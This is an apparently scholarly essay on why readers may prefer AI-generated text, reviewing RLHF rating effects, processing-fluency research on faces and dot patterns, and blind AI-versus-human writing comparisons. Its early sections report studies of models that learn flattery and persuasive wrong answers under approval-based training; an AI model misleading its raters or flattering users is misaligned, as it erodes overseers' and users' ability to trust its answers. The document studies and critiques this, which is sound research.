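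Several changes went into the update at once, so we can't isolate the effect of thumbs-up ratings. But the update shows that people can approve of individual answers and still object to the model that produces them. These users were also rating replies to their own messages, which may matter. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people judged replies to somebody else's opinion and chose the flattering version only about half the time, while the assistants acting as judges chose it in 75 to 85% of pairs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when the rater also wrote the prompt, but they haven't tested this.

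### Convincing but wrong answers

An answer can also win approval by seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After RLHF, their approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. In a similar test with computer programs, approval rose by 14 points, again with little change in correctness.

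In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later went through the study's code and found serious problems. Training had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what was left. The reward model was given no passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to be right, and its reward can't distinguish a true argument from an invented one, so it has little to learn except how to sound plausible.

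Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the experiment with full passages, a newer model and room to reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. The original study's first author defended the shortened passages, saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help checking arguments. They did not rerun the human ratings, the programming test or the other version of the reading test.

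The claim that still holds is narrower than the original title. Training on approval is likely to produce persuasive wrong answers when neither the model nor the rater can check the facts. If both can check them, the model may instead learn to give correct answers, since that is an effective way to win approval.

### What else an AI text might win on

Suppose somebody asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend and prefers an AI assistant's reply to a stranger's. The assistant's reply is four paragraphs long, sets out the options in order and takes the asker's side, while the stranger's is two lines long. Training on ratings can encourage all three traits, and any of them could explain the preference, even if the assistant's sentences were no more typical than the stranger's.

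The rewriting experiment suggests which traits other than typicality might explain the preference. People favoured lists about as much as reward models did, so clear organisation could well win votes in practical writing, though it is unlikely to in a short story. Padding and jargon are weaker candidates, since reward models favour them more than readers do. Warmth probably matters most when the text addresses the person judging it. Length needs separate treatment in any comparison with human writing, because it can influence judges directly and also lower the average surprise score.

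## Why people like what is easy to process

The third premise of the argument is that readers tend to like typical writing because typical things are easy to take in. Psychologists have tested this idea mostly on dots, shapes and faces, which are much easier to control than stories.

### What ease is and isn't

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to process. Psychologists divide it into perceptual fluency, the ease of making out what is there, and conceptual fluency, the ease of working out what it means. A tiny font lowers perceptual fluency, and a tangled argument lowers conceptual fluency.

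People often confuse ease of processing with things that usually accompany it, such as readability. Readability is a property of the text, and formulas typically estimate it from the length of words and sentences. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024), a review of the field, reports that people judge a simple statement to be truer if they have encountered it before or if it appears in stronger contrast. Both make the statement easier to process without changing its wording or readability.

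Something can also be typical but hard to process. An androgynous face is a very typical human face. Yoo and colleagues report that people who only had to spot faces found androgynous ones easy and liked them, but people who had to sort faces into male and female found the same ones hard and disliked them.

Short, simple wording isn't always easy to understand. Someone who has never heard "Least said, soonest mended" may understand "If you say little now, the quarrel will be over sooner" more quickly. Menninghaus, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelisms and deviations*, note that a few extra words make a proverb less memorable but easier to understand.

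Strictly speaking, something is familiar only if a person has encountered it before. A new detective story can be easy to follow because the reader knows others like it, even though every sentence in it is new. Ease can also make people think they recognise something they have never seen.

### From ease to liking

The best-known theory is in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004). Symmetry, strong contrast, repetition and typicality all make an object easier to process. Ease feels mildly good, perhaps because it signals that recognition is going well, or that the object is familiar and so probably harmless. People then interpret this feeling as their reaction to the object. The feeling has the most influence when the ease is unexpected and its cause is unknown. If people attribute the feeling to something irrelevant, they discount it.

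One experiment changed how easy a picture was to recognise without changing the picture. People looked at slightly degraded pictures of everyday things, such as a desk or a bird. Just before each picture, an outline of the same object or a different one flashed up too briefly for anyone to notice. People recognised the object faster after a matching outline, and a separate group liked the picture more after a matching outline. The outcome can't have been due to some objects being prettier than others.

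A second experiment tested whether people judge by the ease itself or by the feeling it produces. People liked a picture of a lock more if they had just read the word "key" than if they had read an unrelated word. The researchers then played background music and told some people that it might affect their feelings about the pictures. In this group, related words no longer made the pictures more likeable. They told others that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, and this group still preferred pictures that followed related words. This suggests that people rely on the good feeling unless they have another explanation for it.

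The theory is about pleasure that comes without reasoning. Reber and colleagues distinguish this pleasure from aesthetic value, since a painting can please the eye without artistic merit, and a work with merit may give no such pleasure. A reader who says which of two paragraphs they like better is therefore making roughly the kind of judgment the theory covers. A critic who argues about what a novel achieves is making a different kind of judgment, and a rating of "quality" probably mixes the two.

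### Dots, squares and facial muscles

Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006), in *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind*, tested whether people like typical things because they are easy to process. They made two prototypes, each with eight dots placed at random on a grid, and moved the dots to produce distorted versions. At the mildest of four levels of distortion, each dot had a 75% chance of staying where it was, and at the strongest, every dot moved. Students, who never saw the prototypes, first studied 80 distorted patterns labeled "Acks" or "Blubs" depending on the prototype. They then rated the attractiveness of 120 new patterns and finally sorted these into Acks and Blubs as fast as they could.

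A second experiment replaced the random prototypes with a square and a diamond made of dots. The table gives the correlation between how distorted a pattern was and how attractive the students found it. A value of −1 would mean that attractiveness always fell as distortion rose, and 0 would mean no such tendency.

| | Random dots | Square and diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 68 | 66 |
| Distortion and attractiveness | −0.37 | −0.80 |
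| The same, with sorting speed held constant | −0.20 | −0.62 |

The students preferred patterns closer to the prototype and also sorted them faster. When the researchers held sorting speed constant, the preference was weaker but still there. The published correlations imply that speed accounted for about half of the link for random dots, and a little over a third for the square and diamond.

The rest of this preference may have several causes. Sorting speed doesn't capture every kind of ease, and people may dislike a distorted square because it is a poor example of a square or because it is less symmetrical. They may also value typicality for its own sake. The researchers measured speed but did not manipulate it, so some other property of the patterns might have made them quicker to sort and nicer to look at. The order in which students sorted and rated the patterns made no difference, though,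 so the ratings were probably not a by-product of the sorting task.

People might also call a typical pattern attractive without feeling anything about it. To check, Winkielman and colleagues attached electrodes to the faces of 21 students, over the cheek muscle that produces smiles and the brow muscle that produces frowns. In each of ten rounds, a student looked at 15 distortions of one prototype, then at test patterns that included the still unseen prototype and the prototype of an unstudied category. The cheek muscle responded more strongly to the prototype of the studied category within the first second, while the brow muscle showed no difference. The students also rated the prototype of the studied category higher. With so few students, both the cheek response and the ratings are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

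The same test included one distorted pattern that the students had already seen, but it did not reliably increase smiling or liking. Seeing a pattern once thus had less effect on the response to it than seeing 15 related patterns. For writing, this would mean that readers can like a new story more because it is easy to process, provided they have read plenty of similar stories.

### Averaged faces

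The best-known evidence that people prefer typical things comes from research on faces. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton combined portraits of criminals, hoping to find features they shared, and noticed that the composite was better looking than the individual men. Langlois and Roggman later found that composites were more attractive than most of the faces that went into them. Researchers have since found that people also prefer average-looking birds, fish, cars and watches, so the preference can't only be a way of choosing a healthy mate.

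Ease of processing may not be what explains these preferences. Averaging many photographs smooths the skin and evens out lopsided features, and *Perception and Deception* points out that people may like the composite for that reason. Similarly, readers who prefer text sampled at low temperature may just prefer text without misspellings.

Studies of faces have separated the effect of averageness from that of smooth skin, and the removal of blemishes does not fully explain why people find average faces attractive. According to *Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures*, averageness still makes faces more attractive after controlling for smooth skin and symmetry. *Further evidence that averageness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity, predict facial attractiveness* (2025) measured the shape of faces, not their skin. People rated faces with a more average shape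 as more attractive, while symmetry had no significant effect.

Exaggerating certain features can make an average face more attractive. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* (Diel and Lewis, 2022) tested whether people prefer averages among greebles, computer-generated creatures that nobody meets in ordinary life. Twenty students learned to tell individual greebles apart over five days, and 24 others had no training. Neither group found averaged greebles more attractive than normal ones, but training did make greebles with misplaced body parts look more uncanny. Experience with a category may therefore teach people to dislike what is clearly wrong before it teaches them to like what is average, or without ever teaching them to like it. In either case, a model would have an advantage over clumsy writers but not over good ones.

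A composite face is only loosely comparable to machine-written text, because a language model doesn't blend its sources into one average story.

### Faces made by AI

AI-generated faces are a closer parallel, because a model learns from many photographs and then produces a new face. In an experiment reported in *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023), 124 white adults judged white AI faces to be human more often than they did photographs of real white people. They judged 66% of the AI faces to be human, according to Popular Science's *Some people think white AI-generated faces look more real than photographs*.

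Miller and colleagues explain this with the theory of face space, which places each face by how much it differs from an average face at the centre. Most human faces lie fairly near the centre, so a face there looks like what people expect of a human. The AI faces were more average, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones. *Too good to be true*, by Dunn, White and colleagues, also found AI faces more average, and found that people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces did 15% better than a typical sample at telling AI faces from real ones. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) adds that this group was still much worse with AI faces than it usually is at recognising real people.

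But the effect depends on the generator. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, used faces from Adobe Firefly, which uses a newer method than the generators in the earlier studies. Their 172 participants saw each face for under three seconds and judged about 74% of the photographs to be real, but only 43% of the AI faces. They also thought the AI faces would stand out slightly more in a crowd (3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale). So AI faces don't always seem more average or more real than photographs of real people.

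People can like AI-generated faces without mistaking them for real ones. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), 54 people rated the attractiveness of both kinds, and the AI faces averaged 4.58 out of 7 against 3.55 for the real ones. The same people could tell the two kinds apart about 65% of the time.

The difference is large, but it is weak evidence for typicality. Two thirds of the participants said they looked at the skin or other surface details to decide which faces were AI-generated, so the objection about blemishes applies here too. The faces also came from different sources, a commercial website and a research database. Participants remembered the AI faces better than the real ones, although very average faces should be easy to forget. But they did worse when choosing between two AI faces than between two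 real ones. Perhaps these AI faces resembled each other more than they resembled people.

### Typical of something people dislike

Vogel, Ingendahl and Winkielman (2020), in *The Architecture of Prototype Preferences*, found that people's preference for typical examples depends on whether the category is pleasant. If ease simply felt good, people should prefer typical examples of unpleasant things too. The researchers returned to the dot patterns, but showed one category alongside pleasant pictures, such as a puppy, and the other alongside unpleasant ones, such as dental treatment. The prototypes never appeared with a picture. Students then rated how much they liked the patterns, from 1 to 9. The first experiment had 97 students, and the second had 80, who were never told that there were categories.

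| Pictures shown with the category | Prototype | New, less typical patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasant, first experiment | 6.30 | 6.00 |
| Unpleasant, first experiment | 4.01 | 4.20 |
| Pleasant, second experiment | 6.22 | 5.81 |
| Unpleasant, second experiment | 3.35 | 3.68 |

The students liked the prototype more than other patterns when the category had pleasant associations, and less when it had unpleasant ones. Overall, typicality had no effect on liking. The associations moved ratings by two or three points, while typicality moved them by less than half a point.

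A third experiment, with 57 people, also measured sorting speed. People sorted typical patterns faster in both categories. The faster they sorted a pattern, the more they liked it if its category was pleasant, and the less they liked it if its category was unpleasant. The overall dislike of typical patterns in the unpleasant category was not statistically significant this time. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people's feelings about a category apply more strongly to its typical members. If the same is true of writing, someone who dislikes greeting-card verse will most dislike the most typical examples.

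This is awkward for the original theory, and Winkielman co-wrote both papers. It also makes Galton's result with criminals puzzling, since a typical criminal should look unattractive. Vogel and colleagues suggest that the composite may no longer have looked like a criminal. People may ordinarily prefer typical things because most everyday experience is mildly pleasant, so neutral categories pick up good associations. Another possibility is that ease feels good at first, but stronger information about the category then replaces the feeling. On either account, typical prose should help a story with readers who are neutral about stories of that kind or already like them.

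### When difficulty adds to liking

People also seek out difficult art, which a simple preference for ease can't explain. Graf and Landwehr's pleasure-interest model accounts for this by dividing a reaction into two stages, as *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (Husselman, Filho and colleagues, 2024) describes. The first stage is quick and automatic, and ease feels pleasant and difficulty unpleasant. If the object is difficult and the person has some appetite for mental effort, they go on to think about it. If they then find a meaning, the difficulty turns into interest, and they may end up liking the object more than an easy one. If they find none, they are left confused.

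Husselman and colleagues cite a test with abstract art that varied how complex the works were and how easily people could find a meaning in them. People rated complex works as more beautiful than simple ones at the three highest levels of meaning, but complexity made no difference to the ratings at the two lowest levels.

Their own experiments used photographs of graffiti that earlier viewers had found more or less interesting. People liked the more interesting images better, both when they could look freely and when a brief first look preceded a longer one. This fits the model but isn't a very strong test of it, because people will probably like an image they find interesting, whether or not it is difficult.

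Poetry is a better test for a theory of writing. Menninghaus and colleagues had 282 readers rate 96 German texts: 32 poems, 32 humorous couplets and 32 proverbs. Readers found the poems hardest to understand, yet rated them highest on every other scale, including beauty and liking. These ratings don't establish that readers liked the poems for their difficulty, because the three genres also differ in length and subject. Readers may admire a poem about grief more than a two-line joke for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

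The study also compared four versions of each text: the original, one without rhyme, one without metre and one without either. For each version, the researchers counted instances of parallelism and deviation per syllable. Parallelism covers rhyme, metre and other repeated patterns. Deviation is a departure from normal language, such as a shortened word or an unusual word order. The table shows how much a rating changed, on a seven-point scale, when one count rose by one standard deviation and the other stayed the same.

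| Rating | More parallelism | More deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty and liking | +0.52 | −0.38 |
| Comprehensibility | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| Interest | +0.32 | −0.20 |

Based on the pleasure-interest model, the researchers expected deviations to at least make a text more interesting, but they made it less interesting. Most of these deviations are idiosyncrasies as defined earlier, since the poet intended them, yet readers still seem to have rated the texts lower because of them.

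The result is less secure than the table suggests. Poets often deviate from ordinary language to keep a rhyme or a metre, so removing the rhyme or metre usually removed deviations too. Considered alone, deviation was associated with higher ratings on some scales, but it had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for which versions had lost their rhyme and metre. The original texts, which had the most parallelism and generally a good deal of deviation, received the best ratings. A deviation may make a poem slightly less appealing, but the rhyme it makes possible may more than make up for that.

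Rhyme also shows that a text can be easy to process without being typical. Hardly any ordinary writing rhymes, but in a poem that does, each rhyme helps the reader predict the next one. An author with strong habits might have a similar effect over a whole book, as readers learn what to expect. A base model's surprise score would capture some of this, because the model predicts each word from the preceding text, but it can't measure how quickly a particular reader learns the pattern.

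### The theory now

Yoo and colleagues, one of whom helped devise the original theory, now think that the effect of ease depends on what people expect and want. Expectations also affect how easy something is to process. For example, a plain shovel is harder to make sense of in a museum than in a garage. Some researchers equate ease with how well an object matches a person's predictions, and measure the immediate pleasure by how probable the object is under those predictions. This measure resembles the typicality term in the formula for raters' rewards, but it uses the person's probabilities instead of a base model's.

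People also have expectations about how easy something will be to process, and several experiments indicate that ease influences their judgments only when it exceeds those expectations. A Jackson Pollock painting looks chaotic, for example, so a viewer may be pleased to find it easier to take in than expected. The original theory held that people keep enjoying easy things even when they know what is coming, but Yoo and colleagues point out that nobody has tested this.

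People's goals can reverse their preference for what is easy to process. In one experiment, people put in an exploratory frame of mind preferred atypical patterns to typical ones, while a control group did not. In a study of abstract art, one group of viewers was more interested in pictures that seemed new and complex, and a smaller group in pictures they felt able to understand. Content can matter more than novelty or ease of understanding. Picasso's *Guernica* is hard to decipher, but Yoo and colleagues think many people admire it mainly for its anti-war message.

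These additions make the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because it can explain opposite results after the fact. If people prefer the easy text, researchers can say they wanted certainty, and if people prefer the difficult one, researchers can say they wanted a challenge. To avoid this, researchers have to measure or set readers' goals before the readers choose.

### A quick rating and a long read

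Someone comparing pairs of unsigned paragraphs on a paid survey website has little reason to puzzle over a difficult sentence, and probably doesn't ask why one paragraph was easier to read. Ease should have the most influence in these conditions, so readers should choose the more typical paragraph more often than not, unless they dislike that kind of writing. Its advantage should shrink if they are asked which paragraph is more original, because they then have a reason to look for something unusual.

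A person who spends ten hours with a novel they chose, however, expects the sentences to be easy by the third chapter, so the ease may no longer add much to their enjoyment. An odd remark in the first chapter can also make sense by the twentieth. The newer theory therefore predicts that typical writing will lose some or all of its advantage, provided the stranger book rewards the effort. Strangeness that never makes sense would still count against a book, even with an attentive reader.

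This prediction goes well beyond the evidence, most of which comes from things people looked at for a few seconds. It would be simple to test by having the same readers rate complete stories after the opening paragraph and again at the end. If the original theory is right that people keep enjoying ease they have come to expect, the typical stories should keep their higher ratings. If the newer version is right, their advantage should shrink relative to stories whose difficulties the ending resolves.

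## Blind comparisons of AI and human writing

In most comparisons of AI and human writing, readers judge short texts quickly, which is when ease of processing should matter most. In recent comparisons, readers have usually preferred the AI text, but often by a small margin and based on very few texts.

### Six stories and 1,682 readers

The main recent experiment on short stories is *Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six stories. People had written three of the stories, and ChatGPT had written the other three on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated ChatGPT's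 stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were.

Suppose the human stories averaged 5 on a seven-point scale, so a 6% advantage put the AI stories at 5.3. Suppose also that individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. (Only the 6% is not made up.) A randomly chosen reader of an AI story would then give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of a human story about 56% of the time. An advantage of this size matters, but many readers would still prefer the human story.

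The 8% is the more surprising figure, since few experiments measure whether a text is absorbing. The Chinese newspaper 新京报 reports in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) that the questions covered attention, immersion, emotional involvement and mental imagery. So readers found the AI stories absorbing as well as competent. But a short story ends before most people would get bored, so the result may not hold for a novel.

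Sears and Weisberg's experiment was not strictly blind, because every story was labeled as written by a person or by ChatGPT. Half of these labels were false. Readers gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. But human and AI stories carried each label about equally often, so the effect of the labels should cancel out when we compare the average ratings. We can't tell from this experiment whether the AI stories would have had the same advantage among readers who were told nothing.

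Unlike most of the others, the design also has the advantage of showing each reader only one story, much as someone would read it in a magazine. Readers who see two versions side by side may look for differences they wouldn't otherwise have noticed.

### Readers who guess wrong

Sears and Weisberg then asked 905 other adults to read two stories on the same theme and say which one a person had written. About 40% answered correctly in one study and 52% in the other. Participants with more experience with AI systems guessed more accurately, but those more familiar with fiction did not.

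Random guessing could explain the 52% but not the 40%. If roughly half of the 905 participants took part in each study, random guessers would score within five points of 50% about 19 times in 20. Most readers in the study with the 40% result must have shared some mistaken reason for thinking ChatGPT's story was the human one. Perhaps they assumed that a person had written the better story. With so few stories, the result could also be due to one human story that happened to sound machine-written.

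Wrong guesses like these can affect any blind test. Readers who aren't told who wrote each text can still guess, especially if they know that one of the two comes from a machine. Some will then favour the text they think is human, and if most of them guess wrong, their prejudice against AI writing helps the AI text.

### The New York Times quiz

A much larger group took a quiz called "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?", which the journalists Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published in The New York Times on 9 March 2026 (Tures, *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*). Readers saw five pairs of short passages and picked the one they liked better in each pair. According to the quiz's introduction, reproduced in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*, an AI chose "an existing piece of strong writing" and then wrote its own version. The AI was Claude Opus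 4.5, and the human writers included Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin.

According to SmarterX, 54% of the more than 86,000 people who took the quiz preferred the AI passages, an odds ratio of about 1.17. This may overstate the advantage. The quiz had five pairs, so everyone who finished it picked either the AI or the human passage at least three times. If 54% is the share of people who picked the AI at least three times, the AI could have won only about 52% of individual choices.

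*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* reports that readers split evenly on the pair based on McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. After readers had chosen, the quiz gave one of McCarthy's lines as an example of clunky human writing: "As well ask men what they think of stone." A commenter on the essay thought it was perhaps the strongest sentence in any of the passages. McCarthy presumably chose the wording deliberately, so the line is an idiosyncrasy in the sense used here, and it divided readers as an idiosyncrasy might.

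The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, objected that Claude had picked the human samples, that not all of them were especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would recognise one of them at once. The first two problems would help the AI. Recognition probably helps the human author, but those readers also weren't judging blind. FlowingData objected that short passages do not require sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favour people.

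Claude was also rewriting somebody else's scene, so it did not have to think of a subject or decide what was worth describing. The quiz is therefore a poor test of who writes better, if writing includes having something to write about. It is more useful for testing the typicality explanation, because two versions of one scene differ mainly in wording, which low temperature and preference tuning affect most directly.

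### Fantasy authors against ChatGPT

Mark Lawrence, a fantasy novelist, ran a similar contest with complete stories on a blog in August 2025. There were eight stories of about 350 words each, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. ChatGPT wrote four, and Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron wrote one each. The four novelists had sold around 15 million books between them. Readers rated each story out of five and guessed whether a person or an AI had written it.

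Lawrence (2025) reports in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* that the AI stories scored higher on average and that one of them received the highest rating. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* adds that three of the top four stories were by AI and gives the number of readers as 964. Lawrence's counts are higher, with about 3,000 votes on the origin of the first story and 1,129 on the rating of the last.

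Most readers correctly judged whether a human or AI wrote three of the stories, but they were wrong about three others and split almost evenly on the last two. Large majorities correctly identified Lawrence's story as human and mistook Wurts's for AI writing.

Lawrence said the test was not scientifically rigorous. The professional authors normally write long series, and flash fiction is not their strength. The readers had mostly come to the blog for novels, and scores were low overall, with five of the eight stories reaching 3 or more. Many readers also dropped out partway through. The stories apparently came in a fixed order, so only the readers who stayed to the end rated the last ones.

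Two years earlier, Lawrence ran the same kind of test, and the authors did better on the whole. Improvement in the models is the obvious explanation for the reversal, but the stories were also new, and in a test with eight stories, one author's good idea can move a side up several places.

The AI stories also had errors. One reader who commented on the results noticed a continuity error in an AI story that a person would have been very unlikely to make in so short a piece. If readers still preferred the AI stories overall, it can't have been only because those stories had fewer mistakes.

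### Poems by GPT-3.5

The best-known comparison used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. They then asked the model for poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five, without selecting for quality.

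In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, half of them by one poet and half by GPT-3.5 in that poet's style. They identified the origin correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In the second, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Porter and Machery told some of them that a person had written the poems, others that an AI had, and the rest nothing about who wrote them. The AI poems got better ratings for overall quality, beauty and rhythm.

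The computer scientist Ernest Davis published a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. If he is right, the ratings are better evidence about the raters than about the poems. This view has some merit, because about nine in ten participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most, and people generally need practice to acquire a taste for Chaucer or T. S. Eliot.

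I find this a convincing objection to the claim that GPT-3.5 wrote better poems than Eliot. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that untrained readers preferred its poems, which is what Porter and Machery measured. Banality is consistent with the typicality explanation, which predicts that banal poems will do well with people who rarely read poetry. Davis also knew which poems came from a machine, and that knowledge tends to lower people's opinion of a text.

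The criticism that the AI poems are incompetent is harder to reconcile with the explanation that readers prefer AI writing partly because training and sampling remove errors. A line with faulty meter or a forced rhyme is usually an error. If readers preferred the AI poems despite these faults, they must have liked something else about them, such as how easy they were to understand.

### Comparisons that people win

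In most older studies of AI poetry, however, including one by Gunser and colleagues, readers preferred human poems. Weaker models may not fully explain why the results differ, since GPT-3.5 did not write strong poetry either. Some of the difference may come from which poems the researchers used.

Research on stories offers contrary evidence on the quality for which *Bot or not* found the larger effect. Haoran Chu of the University of Florida and a colleague compared human stories with those of the latest version of ChatGPT in 2024. The AI stories were nearly as good, but Chu concluded that AI was "still weaker at writing engaging stories than people are" (University of Florida, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, 2024). According to Down To Earth, the research involved more than 2,000 participants, and the human stories generally drew readers in more deeply whichever label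 they carried. The article compares the appeal of predictable stories to that of averaged faces, so it evidently takes the typicality explanation seriously, but it doesn't treat typicality as enough to make a story absorbing.

ChatGPT may have become better at absorbing readers between the two studies. But the studies also used different stories, and either result could depend on a few good or bad ones. In the comparison by Tutone and colleagues, which used 200 stories, human raters favoured the AI on only a few qualities, a result between those of the other two studies.

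An experiment on personal stories produced both results. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, participants supplied their own story, then rated their empathy for other people's stories and for ChatGPT's. The effect size *d* is the difference between the two average ratings, divided by the standard deviation.

| Source of ChatGPT's story | Human story | ChatGPT's story | Effect size (*d*) |
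| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An existing collection | 4.01 | 3.83 | 0.24 in favour of people |
| Written from the participant's own story | 3.96 | 4.30 | 0.47 in favour of ChatGPT |

When the stories were unlabeled, ChatGPT's lost to human ones if both came from collections, but won if ChatGPT could tailor them to the reader. A story that echoes the reader's own experience may be easy to take in, but it is also about something the reader cares about, so this advantage probably has little to do with typical prose.

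### Sympathetic replies, justifications and titles

AI text also does well in replies to people in difficulty, even against replies from specialists. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants in total. The participants read descriptions of personal experiences, each with replies from an AI and from a person. They preferred the AI's replies and rated them as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders. They also did so when they knew which replies were the AI's.

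The participants were judging replies to someone else, so the AI didn't win by flattering them, although it may have won by being supportive towards the person described. Crisis responders normally talk with someone over time, and a single written reply gives them no chance to ask a question and listen to the answer. The result is therefore good evidence of how caring a written reply seems, but weaker evidence of which reply would do more for someone in distress.

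Warmth doesn't help much when the task is to give reasons. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, written by people and by language models. They recognised the source more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and overall they did not agree with one kind more than the other. Simple statements seem truer when they are easy to process, so if this ease gave AI text a general advantage, we might expect people to agree with it more. Perhaps people look past the wording when deciding whether they agree.

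A conventional title for a scientific paper is usually a good one, which is almost the opposite of how poems work. Sebo, Nie and Wang (2025), in *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, had judges compare published titles with ChatGPT's. The judges chose ChatGPT's 61.8% of the time, an odds ratio of about 1.6 and a clearer win than in the Times quiz. A title has to describe the study in the form readers expect. A model trained on millions of titles should be very good at this, whereas the researchers who wrote the published ones were hired for other skills.

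### Why more readers can't replace more stories

Several of these studies have a very large number of readers but only a handful of texts. Adding readers gives a more precise measure of how much people like those texts, but not of how much they would like others.

Go back to the made-up seven-point scale, on which the AI stories were ahead by 0.3 points and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5. Now suppose that some stories are simply better than others, so that the true averages of stories by the same kind of author have a standard deviation of 0.5. With *s* stories and *r* readers on each side, the standard error of the difference between AI and human stories is

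standard error = √(2 × (0.5²/*s* + 1.5²/*r*))

The *s* term reflects chance in which stories are included in the test, and the *r* term reflects chance in which readers take part.

| Stories in total | Readers in total | Error from readers alone | Error from stories alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1,682 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 16,820 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 60 | 1,682 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

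If we ignore the variation between stories, a lead of 0.3 is four times the standard error and looks overwhelming. If we include it, the lead is smaller than the standard error and could easily arise between authors who were equally good on average. Adding ten times as many readers would barely change this standard error, but using ten times as many stories with the same readers would cut it to about half the lead.

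The true spread between stories could be smaller than 0.5, and matching the themes, as Sears and Weisberg did, removes some of it. But a cruder calculation shows the problem without the made-up numbers. If ChatGPT's story and the human one were equally likely to win on each theme, ChatGPT's would still win on all three one time in eight.

Lawrence's result looks much weaker when we count stories instead of votes. If we ranked four AI and four human stories at random, AI stories would take at least three of the top four places 24% of the time. In the Times quiz, the sampling error from 86,000 readers is well under half a percentage point. But if the AI's share varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error with five pairs would be 3.6 points, and a result of 54% would be only slightly more than one standard error from an even split.

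Even so, readers did prefer those particular AI stories, and several studies that reach the same result with different texts are stronger evidence than any one of them. Porter and Machery's study is stronger here because it used 50 poems on each side, although the human poems came from only ten poets. I would put more weight on the agreement between studies if I were sure that tests in which readers preferred the human writing got as much attention.

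### Who chooses the texts

A researcher who asks a model for several stories and uses the best one gives the model an advantage that the human writers may not have. The best of five attempts is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the model's average. In the example, this is 0.58 points, almost twice the lead we were trying to explain.

Experiments on poetry suggest that AI writing does better in blind comparisons when a person selects the best outputs. Köbis and Mossink found that people couldn't distinguish AI poems from human ones when a person had picked the best AI poems, but could when the AI poems were chosen at random. Hitsuwari and colleagues found that AI haiku did better than human haiku only with human involvement. Porter and Machery avoided selecting for quality by using the first five poems generated. Selection isn't always unfair, since people who use a model often ask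 for several drafts and keep one, but the credit then belongs to both the model and its user.

The choice of human texts matters just as much. A passage from a novel wasn't written to stand alone. McCarthy's sentence about stone is part of a speech, and readers of the preceding chapters know who is talking and why. Claude wrote its version to be complete at that length. Short excerpts therefore put the human author at a disadvantage, and they don't test whether a model could sustain a novel.

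Imitation can cause a similar problem. A model that writes "in the style of" a poet can use the features that readers associate with that poet and leave out the rest. The poet's real poems may not have those features, so readers who take an imitation for the original may only be recognising a caricature. This mostly affects guesses about authorship, but someone who thinks a poem is genuine may also rate it more highly.

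Length is easier to control, and Lawrence's test did so by keeping all the stories to about 350 words. In tests without such a limit, a longer text may win because it has more detail or lose because it takes more time to read. Length is a particular problem when comparing sympathetic replies, since a reader may take a longer reply as a sign that the writer cared more.

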